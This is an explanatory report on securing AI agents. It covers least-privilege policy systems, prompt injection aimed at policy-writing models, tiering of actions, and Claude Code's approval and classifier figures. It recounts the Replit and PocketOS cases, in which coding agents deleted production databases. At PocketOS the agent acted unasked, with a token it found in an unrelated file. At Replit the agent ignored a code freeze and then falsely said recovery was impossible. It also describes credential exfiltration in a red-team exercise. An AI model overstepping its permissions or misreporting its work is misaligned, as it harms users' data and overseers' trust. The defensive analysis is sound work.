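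Betser and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded less often than with any of the benchmark's original defences, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. Cost roughly doubled, and tasks took about 1.85 times as long. The results for competing systems such as Progent come from those systems' own papers, so differences in models and settings may explain part of the gap. The second model is also a possible weakness. It doesn't see the agent's reasoning, but it reads a progress summary that draws on tool results, so planted text could reach it.

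*PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes that submitting a task should authorize only the specific operations it implies. A request to transfer $100 to Bob would authorize that one transfer, whereas an ordinary OAuth scope would authorize the use of the transfer function. The user's words in effect become the policy, which is very precise when they give the amount and the recipient. A request like "Pay Bob what I owe him" is harder to authorize this precisely, because the amount has to come from an invoice or a message that somebody else may have written.

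*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests giving an agent a budget for extra access. The agent has a small set of permanent permissions and can borrow others, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each loan expires and uses part of the budget, which refills over time. The agent can see how much of the budget each loan would use, so it can choose a plan that needs less access or return access it no longer needs. A separate component issues the credentials and enforces the budget, which matters because a model has no inherent reason to conserve it.

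The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties, according to the multiplier

1 / (1 − share of the combination already held)

When the system applies the multiplier to Meta's rule against combining three risky properties, it uses 1.5 for a session with one property and 3 for a session with two. It refuses any request that would add the third. A session keeps a property even after the agent gives up the corresponding access, because the text the agent has read is still in the model's input. In the GitHub demonstration, the agent therefore could not have regained the right to publish by giving up its access to the private repositories.

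A 2004 report by the JASON advisory group already proposed that people in the intelligence community exchange risk tokens for access. Parkinson and colleagues present a concept and a research agenda for applying this idea to agents, but leave open how well it works in practice. The concept does address a real problem, since 6 of 11 agents in a study they cite chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

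The five designs leave different gaps, which a reviewer can look for before running any attack.

| System | Who or what sets the limits | What an attacker might still use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progent | A model writes rules, and a solver sends expansions for approval | Any argument that the rules leave unrestricted |
| MiniScope | An optimisation program selects scopes, and the user approves them | Any function within an approved scope, with any arguments |
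| AgenTRIM | Risk labels limit the available tools, and a model judges high-risk calls | All low-risk tools, and any high-risk call that the judge wrongly approves |
| PAuth | The user's request determines the permitted operations | An ambiguous request |
| Elastic least privilege | The owner and the security team set limits and prices | Any access that the agent can afford within those limits |

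### Attacks on the model that writes the policy

An attacker who knows about Progent can try to manipulate its policy as well as the agent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes this risk in an earlier version of Progent, where malicious tool results may cause the update mechanism to relax the policy's limits.

 

Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks on their current version, again accepting every update automatically. One planted a conditional instruction telling the policy-writing model to allow all tools, and another reminded it to permit whatever the attack needed. The third used AgentVigil, a program that searches for effective injections. The attack success rate rose only slightly. This is better evidence than a test that uses only standard attacks, but the system's own designers chose the attacks, and an outsider might find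 others.

The design reduces the exposure in two ways. The model first decides, without seeing the tool's result, whether an update might be needed, so planted text can't influence that decision. If the model then proposes an expansion, the solver sends it for approval. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a stricter arrangement for coding agents. It sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any text from the repository is available, so text planted there can't influence the limit. However, a wrong early prediction could leave the agent without access it needs.

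Both designs rely on the user's request being safe. Shi and colleagues assume it is, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste in text from web pages or other untrusted sources. If an employee pastes a customer's message into a request, a planted instruction could influence Progent's first policy. The solver would not flag this, because it has no earlier policy to compare with the first one. A person would have to review the first policy, or the software would have to keep the pasted text away from the model that writes the policy.

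### How often do the systems refuse legitimate actions?

A false refusal happens when the system blocks a call that the task needs. Task completion measures false refusals only indirectly, because an agent may complete the task another way. Progent's default error message includes an instruction to try other tools or arguments.

Suppose an agent makes 400 legitimate calls across 50 tasks, and the policy wrongly blocks eight of them, each in a different task. The agent finds another way in six tasks and fails in two. The false refusal rate is 2% of calls, but 4% of tasks fail. The six workarounds also take time, and they may produce worse results. Shi and colleagues report completed tasks rather than wrongly blocked calls, so their results don't show how often this happens.

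They report that 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. The share of tasks interrupted can be higher, because a task can involve several updates. If a task had ten updates, each with an independent 6% chance of needing approval, it would have about a 46% chance of interrupting someone at least once.

Results also depend on the tasks tested. A policy based on the user's request works well when the request contains everything the agent needs, but it is more likely to block useful work when the agent has to follow legitimate instructions in a document, such as the to-do list. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful third-party instructions and longer tasks with changing plans. A defence that scores well on AgentDojo could block more legitimate actions on AgentDyn.

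### Using a benchmark score in a review

A good benchmark score is a reason to consider a design, and it can help a reviewer choose between suppliers that ran the same test with the same models. It does not give the probability that the reviewer's own agent will resist an attack, because the benchmark has different tools and data and an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again.

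For the reporting assistant, the reviewer could start with the rules for a few typical tasks. A rule that allows `send_email` only to the auditor is useful, but one that allows any recipient should fail the review even if no test attack has succeeded. The tester should then bypass the model and submit a harmful policy update directly, such as one that adds an outside address. This shows whether the approval step works when an attack on the policy-writing model has fully succeeded.

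The tester must also look for tool calls that never reach the check. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent's proxy mode, which protects an existing agent without changing its code, cannot cover built-in tools that bypass the MCP connection. If the assistant has a built-in command line, the tester should try to send a file through it.

To measure false refusals, the company can run the assistant on last month's reports in a test environment and have the finance team examine every blocked call. The team should record how many of those calls were necessary, how many reports remained unfinished and how often the assistant asked for approval. The company should repeat these tests when it replaces the model that writes the policies, even if the agent stays the same, because attack success in Shi and colleagues' experiments ranged from 1% to just under 5% depending on that model.

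## The Replit database deletion, 2025: separating low-risk from high-impact actions

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still make mistakes, and the harm can range from a few seconds wasted on a mistaken search to a business halted by a mistaken deletion. Reviewers therefore sort actions into action tiers, each with its own level of risk and set of safeguards. The strictest safeguards are for high-impact actions, where an error would cause serious harm or be hard to reverse.

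In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Replit, a California company, lets people build software by describing what they want, and its platform did not separate such deletions from harmless actions. Lemkin had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts and had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software.

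### What the customer reported and what the company confirmed

Lemkin described the project on X while it was under way, and SaaStr later published a longer account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X on 20 July. The table compares the two sides, using Masad's statements as quoted by Fortune (2025) and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

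| | Lemkin's side | Replit's side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | The agent deleted 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. | The agent, working in development, deleted data from the production database. Masad gave no figures. |
| Freeze | The agent kept making changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. | Masad acknowledged the complaint about freezes but did not confirm the warnings. |
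| Recovery | The agent replied that recovery was impossible, which was false. | The agent did not have access to the right internal documentation. |
| Cause | The agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty. | Masad promised an investigation. |

NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a refund and a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published the postmortem, so the cause of the deletion is the least certain part. The word "panicked" comes from the agent's output after Lemkin asked for an explanation. A language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the command, so an investigator should start from the log of commands.

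The data survived, and Lemkin wrote on 18 July, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers database changes. Lemkin could have started the recovery sooner if he had consulted that documentation instead of the agent.

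The agent could reach the live data without breaking into anything. In an announcement carried by PulseAugur, Replit acknowledged that its apps had until then used a single database for both development and live customer data. SaaStr admits it never suspected this.

### The changes Replit made

Replit announced four main changes:

- Apps get separate development and production databases, and the agent works on the development one.
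- Users can restore a whole project, including its database, more easily.
- The agent can consult Replit's internal documentation, so it should give better answers about recovery.
- A planning mode lets users discuss the project with the agent without any changes to the code.

Only the first would have prevented the deletion. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode enforces a freeze, presumably because the agent can still make changes in normal mode.

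According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. However, changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, still reach production when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of production, and waits for the user's approval. A reviewer should pay attention to the publishing step because the agent's work can still affect live data there. For example, if the agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, the data in that column is lost.

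An app can also use an outside database through a connection stored in its settings. Replit's restriction on its own production database would not protect that database.

### A similar deletion at PocketOS, 2026

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was working in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete the production volume.

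In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had used a token with access to the customer's whole account. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but deletions made through the API took effect immediately.

Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited and that each is "effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, though the token creation process did not make this option obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But Crane's complaint is partly justified, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in which resources they cover, and none is limited to one kind of action, such as managing domains.

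Crane first restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers had to reconstruct recent bookings from payment records and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) then announced that deletions through the API would also be delayed by 48 hours.

### Why an instruction does not separate the tiers

Lemkin's freeze was text in a conversation, and PocketOS also relied on text. After the deletion, the agent's output included a rule against destructive git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code). Crane writes that this rule matches Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the quoted rule did not name the action the agent took.

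Better wording of the rules might have helped, but neither the database nor Railway's interface had access to them. Each received a valid command with a valid credential and carried it out. Telling an agent not to take an action does not move that action into a stricter tier if the agent's credential still permits it.

An administrator can enforce a freeze by withdrawing the agent's write permission at the start and restoring it at the end. Any deletion the agent attempts during the freeze then fails. In PostgreSQL, which Replit uses, however, the account that owns a table can delete it even if the administrator has withdrawn its other permissions, so the agent must use an account that doesn't own the tables. A tester can check the freeze by creating a disposable table in production and trying to delete it with the agent's credential.

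### Classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility

The joint guidance does not explain how to combine its three criteria for classifying actions, which are impact, likelihood and reversibility.

Impact is the harm that the worst plausible error would cause. The reviewer should estimate it from every call the tool accepts, because the calls its designers had in mind may be much less dangerous. Likelihood is how often the agent will get the action wrong, including when an attacker has planted instructions. Reversibility depends on whether somebody can restore the earlier state, how long that takes and what remains lost. Tomašev and colleagues count a financial trade, a deleted database and an email to an outsider as irreversible, and a drafted email or a flagged database entry as reversible.

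Multiplying likelihood by cost is a useful start. Suppose an agent edits 1,000 contact records a month, 2% of the edits are wrong, and each error costs $5 to fix. It also deletes 20 old tables a month. Each deletion has a 0.01% chance of removing a table the company needs, which would cost $500,000.

edits: 1,000 × 0.02 × $5 = $100 a month

deletions: 20 × 0.0001 × $500,000 = $1,000 a month

The deletions are the greater risk, although each is 200 times less likely to be wrong. But the average loss is misleading, because the company would probably lose nothing for years and then half a million dollars at once. The 0.01% error rate is also mostly a guess, and if the true rate is 1%, the expected loss is $100,000 a month. Lemkin would presumably have thought a deletion during a code freeze very unlikely.

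A safer method is to set an action's minimum tier by its impact and reversibility, and to use likelihood only to move it into a stricter tier. For example, an agent that reads messages from strangers might need approval for a change that another agent can make freely. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

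| Tier | Examples | Safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Read | Look up an order, or query a read-only copy of the customer database | A read-only credential limited to the data the task needs |
| 2. Reversible change | Draft an email, flag an entry, or edit a test database | A separate credential for writing, a saved earlier version, and an undo procedure that somebody has tested |
| 3. External or costly action | Email a customer, pay an invoice, or publish an app | Enforced limits on recipients, single amounts and totals, with a person's approval for anything outside them |
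| 4. Irreversible or security-relevant action | Delete a production database, erase logs or backups, or change permissions | No standing credential, and a person's approval of the exact action before the system issues one for a single use |

The third tier is more permissive than the joint guidance, which asks for a human checkpoint on network egress and therefore on every email to an outsider. The agencies also want any request to delete logs or audit records to be quarantined until a person approves it, which fits the fourth tier.

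Reading does not always belong in the first tier. Reading a medical file may need stricter safeguards even though it changes nothing, because nobody can undo the disclosure. At PocketOS, the agent opened a file and obtained a token that could delete production data, so files containing keys and tokens should also be outside the first tier.

An action's tier also depends on the environment. Deleting a table can be undone in a test database with a saved copy, but not in a production database without backups. A database that starts with sample data may hold real customer data a week later. The reviewer should record the conditions behind each classification, such as "test data only", so that somebody notices when they no longer hold.

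### Enforcing the tiers

Separate credentials are the most direct way to enforce tiers. The agent's usual credential might permit only reading, and a second might permit reversible changes, but none would permit deleting a database. This works only if the agent can't find a stronger credential. The reviewer should search the machine where the agent runs, including configuration files and old project folders, and list what each key or token permits. At PocketOS, such a search could have found the domain token.

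Test and production environments should have separate databases and separate credentials. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also worked in production. At Replit, the two environments shared a database. A tester can check for both problems by adding a recognisable row to the test database, confirming that it doesn't appear in production, and trying the test credential on the production system. Real customer data should stay out of the test environment, because a copy there is still confidential even if losing it would do no harm.

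The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend defining roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" (the agent that carries out actions). For a refund, a reading agent could study the customer's emails and pass on only an order number and an amount. The acting agent would check both against the company's records before paying. If the reading agent could pass on free text, an instruction planted in an email could reach the acting agent.

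Delaying deletion gives people time to prevent the loss. Railway's delay is 48 hours, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days. The right length depends on how quickly people will notice the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday, a 48-hour delay ends at 18:00 on Sunday, before staff return on Monday morning. They need either a longer delay or an alert that reaches somebody at the weekend. The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted items.

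Backups should be stored where the agent's credentials cannot reach them. Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. Abdelwahab explains that the agent's call also made the backups look unavailable to the customer, though Railway kept separate off-site copies for disaster recovery. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too. A customer should not depend on a supplier's emergency copies unless the contract promises access to them.

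The age of the backup determines how much data is lost. A nightly backup limits the loss to about a day, while Crane's three-month-old copy left three months of bookings to reconstruct. Replit lets customers restore a production database to an earlier moment, going back 7 or 28 days depending on their plan. The reviewer should ask staff to restore a backup in a test environment, following written instructions and without the agent's help.

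Suppliers can also remove a dangerous command from a tool. Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that version 8 of Prisma, a program for working with databases, has no reset command. This makes one kind of accident less likely. But an agent with a command line and a powerful database credential can send a deletion command directly, so the credential still needs limits.

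### One tool can span several tiers

The tier table classifies actions, but companies usually grant agents access to tools, and one tool may perform actions from every tier. With a command shell, an agent can list the files in a folder (tier 1), copy one (tier 2), send it to an outside server (tier 3) or erase a disk (tier 4). The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume with an ordinary command for sending web requests.

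The joint guidance gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs security patches. The organisation gives it broad write access to the file system, because installing patches requires changing files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, although patching is routine maintenance and clearing the logs destroys evidence.

By default, a tool should go in the tier of the most dangerous call it can make. For a command shell, this would mean approval for every command, including harmless ones. The alternative is to classify each call by its arguments. For a tool that sends commands to a database, the rules might look like this:

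| Call | Tier |
| --- | --- |
| `SELECT` on an approved table | 1 |
| `UPDATE` of up to ten rows in the test database | 2 |
| `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` or `GRANT` in production | 4 |
| Anything the rules don't recognise | 4 |

`SELECT` reads data, `DROP` deletes a table, `TRUNCATE` empties one, and `GRANT` gives an account more permissions. The last row matters most because, with it in place, an incomplete list causes unnecessary approvals instead of unnoticed deletions.

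Arguments can still be misleading. A `SELECT` command can call a function stored in the database that changes data. Running the command on a read-only copy prevents this. A shell command such as `python cleanup.py` is harder to classify because its effect depends on what is in the file, which the agent may have just written. For shells, limiting what the whole environment can reach is usually safer than trying to recognise every bad command.

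Classifying calls by their arguments also takes work, because somebody has to write the rules, test them, and update them when the tool changes. Some legitimate calls will wait for approval because the rules don't recognise them. If an agent mostly needs five database queries, the company can avoid much of this by replacing the general tool with five narrow ones, each clearly in one tier. The agent then can't run a sixth query until somebody adds a tool for it.

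### Small actions can add up

Suppose a company requires approval for payments above $1,000, and an agent makes 20 payments of $950 each. None of them needs approval, so $19,000 leaves the company without anyone reviewing it. An attacker might split the payments deliberately, but an agent stuck in a loop could do the same by accident.

The remedy is a cumulative limit, which restricts the total effect of many actions. The joint guidance recommends rate limits to control an agent's use of resources, but doesn't mention limits on totals. A rate limit of 20 payments an hour would not have stopped any of these payments. With a cumulative limit of $3,000, a payment of p dollars goes through automatically only if

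p ≤ $1,000 and S + p ≤ $3,000

where S is the total the agent has paid without approval in the past 24 hours. The first three payments bring S to $2,850. The fourth would bring it to $3,800, so it waits for a person, as do the other 16.

The daily limit should cover a rolling 24 hours. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could pay $2,850 at 23:50 and again at 00:10. Even with a rolling limit, a patient attacker could still take $2,850 a day, or $85,500 in 30 days. Adding a monthly limit would reduce that loss.

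The company also has to decide which payments count towards the total. If each agent has its own total, five agents can pay $14,250 in a day. If each supplier has its own, an attacker can get around the limit by inventing more suppliers. A single total for all agents that use the same bank account prevents both problems. It requires the kind of shared record that Zhou and Zhang propose for delegated purchases, and payments have to wait if that record is unavailable.

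Cumulative limits are also useful for other actions. An agent allowed to delete up to ten records per call without approval could delete all 1,206 executive records in Lemkin's database in 121 calls. A limit of 50 deleted records a day would stop it after five calls. The limit should count records, because a limit on calls would treat deleting one record the same as deleting ten.

These limits also interrupt legitimate work. If the 20 payments are genuine invoices at the end of the month, 17 of them wait for review, which takes someone 51 minutes at three minutes each. An attacker who can trigger small payments could also use up the limit to delay the company's real ones. Past data can help set the amount. If the agent's highest legitimate total in any 24 hours of the past year was $2,600, a limit of $3,000 should rarely interrupt anyone. A company that regularly pays $15,000 at the end of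 the month might set a higher limit for those days and approve the list of invoices in advance.

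## Permission prompts in Claude Code: what human approval adds

The stricter action tiers and the cumulative limits both rely on asking a person for approval, which protects a company only if that person reads the request and can judge it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows how hard this is. It runs on the developer's machine, where it can edit files, run commands and reach the network. By default, it used to ask before every file change and command, but now a second model makes most of those decisions.

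### The permission modes

A session runs in one of six modes, which the table summarises from Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to other actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Reading files in the project folder, and commands that only read | The user decides |
| `acceptEdits` | The same, plus file edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
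| Plan | Reading and research | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, edits in the project folder, and whatever a classifier lets through | The classifier blocks them |
| `dontAsk` | What Manual mode allows, plus actions approved in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Deny rules still block, and ask rules still prompt |

The classifier is a separate language model that reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode began as a research preview on one subscription plan. In August 2026 it became the default for individual and team subscribers. Interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan now start in auto mode unless a setting overrides it, and administrators can turn it off. Scripted runs with no person present start in Manual mode, and Claude Code denies any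 call that needs approval unless someone has arranged that approval in advance.

### How auto mode handles an action

1. Claude Code first applies the rules that the user and the organisation have set. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule prompts the user, and a narrow allow rule lets the action through. Auto mode ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. It lets through read-only actions and edits in the project folder. Exceptions include the first read outside that folder, which prompts the user, and changes to the agent's own configuration, which go to the classifier.
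3. Most other actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to access permissions, among many others.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

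A few actions, such as a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the home directory, skip the classifier and go straight to the user. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

The permission mode determines whether a command may run, and a separate control, the sandbox, limits what the command can reach while running. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains that the operating system enforces the file and network limits. A sandboxed command can read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. Under the standard settings, Claude Code can retry a command outside the sandbox, so a reviewer should check whether the organisation has turned this off.

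The user can also state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that would break it. But the limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for users who need a guarantee. Lemkin's code freeze at Replit was also a limit stated in conversation.

The default rules change between versions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* listed pushing code directly to a repository's main branch as a blocked action, but the current defaults allow it. Reviewers should therefore print the installed version's rules, which takes one command, and compare them after updates.

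### Anthropic's figures

All the figures in this table come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission prompts that users approved | 93%, later 97% | Usage data |
| Reduction in prompts with the sandbox | 84% | Anthropic's own measurement |
| Harmless actions the classifier blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees |
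| Overeager actions the classifier missed | 17% | 52 real cases from employees' sessions |
| Attempts to send data out that it missed | 5.7% | 1,000 synthetic cases |
| Dangerous commands that people missed | 86.4% | 1,053 paid testers, one command each |
| The same commands that auto mode missed | 11% | The same 1,053 commands |

The approval rate alone doesn't show how carefully users review prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports an 84% reduction in prompts, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

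The 17% is the most relevant error rate, because those 52 actions came from real work in which the agent went further than the user had authorized. It is also the least precise, since 52 cases, treated as a random sample, are compatible with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. At the time, the classifier ran on an older model than today's default, so the current rate may differ. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorize overwriting the repository's history.

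Anthropic accepted some of those misses in return for fewer interruptions. The classifier's fast first stage, used alone, missed 6.6% of the 52 actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage rechecks the calls that the first stage blocks. Adding it cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human testers with auto mode. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 937. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding human approval would have raised the total blocked to 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

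The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers at work might be more careful. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the controlled test because a model graded the sessions and users who choose auto mode may do different work.

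Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% even without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of what the classifier contributes. Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation. Later in August, a security researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode in very small samples, as Crosley (2026) recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

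### Consent fatigue

Consent fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from having to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The obvious remedy is to send fewer requests.

Suppose a developer gets 200 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, or one every five days. The company then improves its action tiers, which removes 180 of the 200 daily prompts but none of the harmful ones.

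| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts in five days | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful prompts among them | 1 | 1 |
| Share that is harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Time for each prompt, at 50 minutes a day | 15 seconds | 2.5 minutes |

The developer now has ten times as long to examine each request and a better reason to do so. 20 requests a day are also few enough for a security reviewer to check afterwards and look for any that the developer should have refused.

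The change does not guarantee that the developer will catch the harmful request. A developer who approves every request is still right 99 times out of 100, and the harmful action goes through as before.

The example also assumes that every harmful action still triggers a prompt under the new tiers. If half of the harmful actions now run without one, the share of remaining prompts that are harmful still rises, to about one in 200. But the company is safer overall only if the developer catches more than twice as large a share of the harmful prompts as before. The reviewer should therefore examine a sample of the actions that no longer need approval. To find out whether people read the remaining prompts, the company can use Anthropic's method of occasionally showing an alarming request that does nothing if approved.

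### Independent studies of human review

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

One group decided on every action and approved the seven unrequested ones 40% of the time. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to people for a decision. As with the tiering in the example above, this group saw fewer prompts, and a larger share of them were unwanted. People in this group were no stricter, and approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time.

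A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so users' confidence in an approval system is poor evidence that it works.

The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to study fatigue over weeks of work, and no real money or data was at stake. Some of the unrequested actions were also mild. In the first group, 88% approved an unnecessary call to the airport, but 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet.

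Yan's first group still refused 60% of the unrequested actions, while participants in Anthropic's test refused 14% of the dangerous commands. One possible reason is that Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The two studies also had different participants, tasks and definitions of a bad action, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

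Other evidence suggests that the wording of a prompt matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval was part of the problem in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. All the reports involve harm, so they don't show how often review succeeds.

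### What an approval request must show

An approval request should state the action, its target, its consequence, whether the action can be undone, and where the request came from. For example, a developer might ask an agent to fix a login error in a test environment, and the agent might propose deleting a storage volume. At PocketOS, an agent deleted a storage volume without asking for approval.

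| Element | Prompt that shows only the command | Complete request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Send this web request? | Delete a storage volume and its backups |
| Target | An identification number | `customer-db`, in production |
| Consequence | Not stated | The booking service stops for every customer |
| Origin | Not stated | The agent proposed this. The developer asked only for a login fix in the test environment. |
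| Reversal | Not stated | Possible for 48 hours |

Ordinary software should fill in these fields from the actual call and trusted records. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. Such an explanation could also mislead a person.

The consequence is the hardest element to supply. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, a request to pay $950 looks harmless unless it also shows that the agent has made 19 similar payments that day. The system can run a shell command in an environment where its effects can be undone, and observe what changes. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems in such an environment and rolls back any command that the approver blocks. This doesn't work for emails or payments,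 which can't be undone.

The approver needs authority over the target and enough knowledge to judge the request. Anthropic considers developers able to evaluate a shell command but doesn't expect this of the office workers who use Cowork, another of its agents. It therefore has Cowork execute code inside a virtual machine with fixed limits.

For the highest tier, the approver should also be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task. In a security exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. When Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, the agent sent out stored credentials 24 times. The employee believed the task was legitimate, so they would probably have approved each step. The agent must not be able to approve its own work either. By default, auto mode blocks Claude from approving its own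 proposed code changes.

If nobody answers an approval request, it should expire without the action taking place. In the terminal, auto mode gives the user two minutes to respond to a recognised attempt to delete a critical directory, then denies the command and lets the agent continue with other work. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further attempts immediately. A company's agent may need to allow hours instead of minutes, and to send the request to a deputy if the first approver is away. Some actions, such as blocking an intruder at night, are harmful to delay. Because an unanswered request should never count as approval, the company should decide in advance whether the agent may take a limited emergency step in such cases.

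### A credential for one approved action

An agent that already has a credential permitting an action can take it without approval, so the fourth tier allows no standing credentials. The credential issued after approval must also be limited to what the person saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites work on "approval laundering", in which the action carried out differs from the one the user approved.

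Suppose an agent requests the deletion of the volume `test-3`. The surrounding software freezes the exact call and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. The approver sees the details and approves the call. The token server issues a credential that contains the fingerprint, works once and expires after five minutes. The hosting service compares the fingerprint with the call it receives, deletes `test-3` and marks the credential as used. If the agent changes the target to `customer-db`, the fingerprints differ and the service refuses the call.

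Many services can't check a fingerprint, but a gateway in front of the service can, provided the agent can't reach the service any other way. The fingerprint must also cover everything that determines what the call does. If the approved call runs a script, the fingerprint must include the script's contents, or the agent could edit the file after approval. The situation can also change after approval. Somebody might attach `test-3` to the production system during those five minutes, so the service should confirm that the volume is still unused before deleting it.

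Claude Code has a limited version of this for network access. A sandboxed command can list the internet hosts it needs, and approval allows access to those hosts for that command only. Otherwise, approving a command lets it run but doesn't limit which credentials on the developer's machine it can use.

A tester can have somebody approve the deletion of one disposable volume, then try to use the credential on a second volume. The tester should also try the credential twice on the approved volume, and try another credential after it has expired. Only the first deletion of the approved volume should succeed.

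### Fixed rules or a model as judge

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Auto mode only partly meets this rule. The classifier is separate from the agent, and an organisation's deny and ask rules apply before the classifier evaluates an action, according to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*. But if no rule covers a risky action, the classifier, itself a model, decides whether it goes ahead, possibly without any person knowing.

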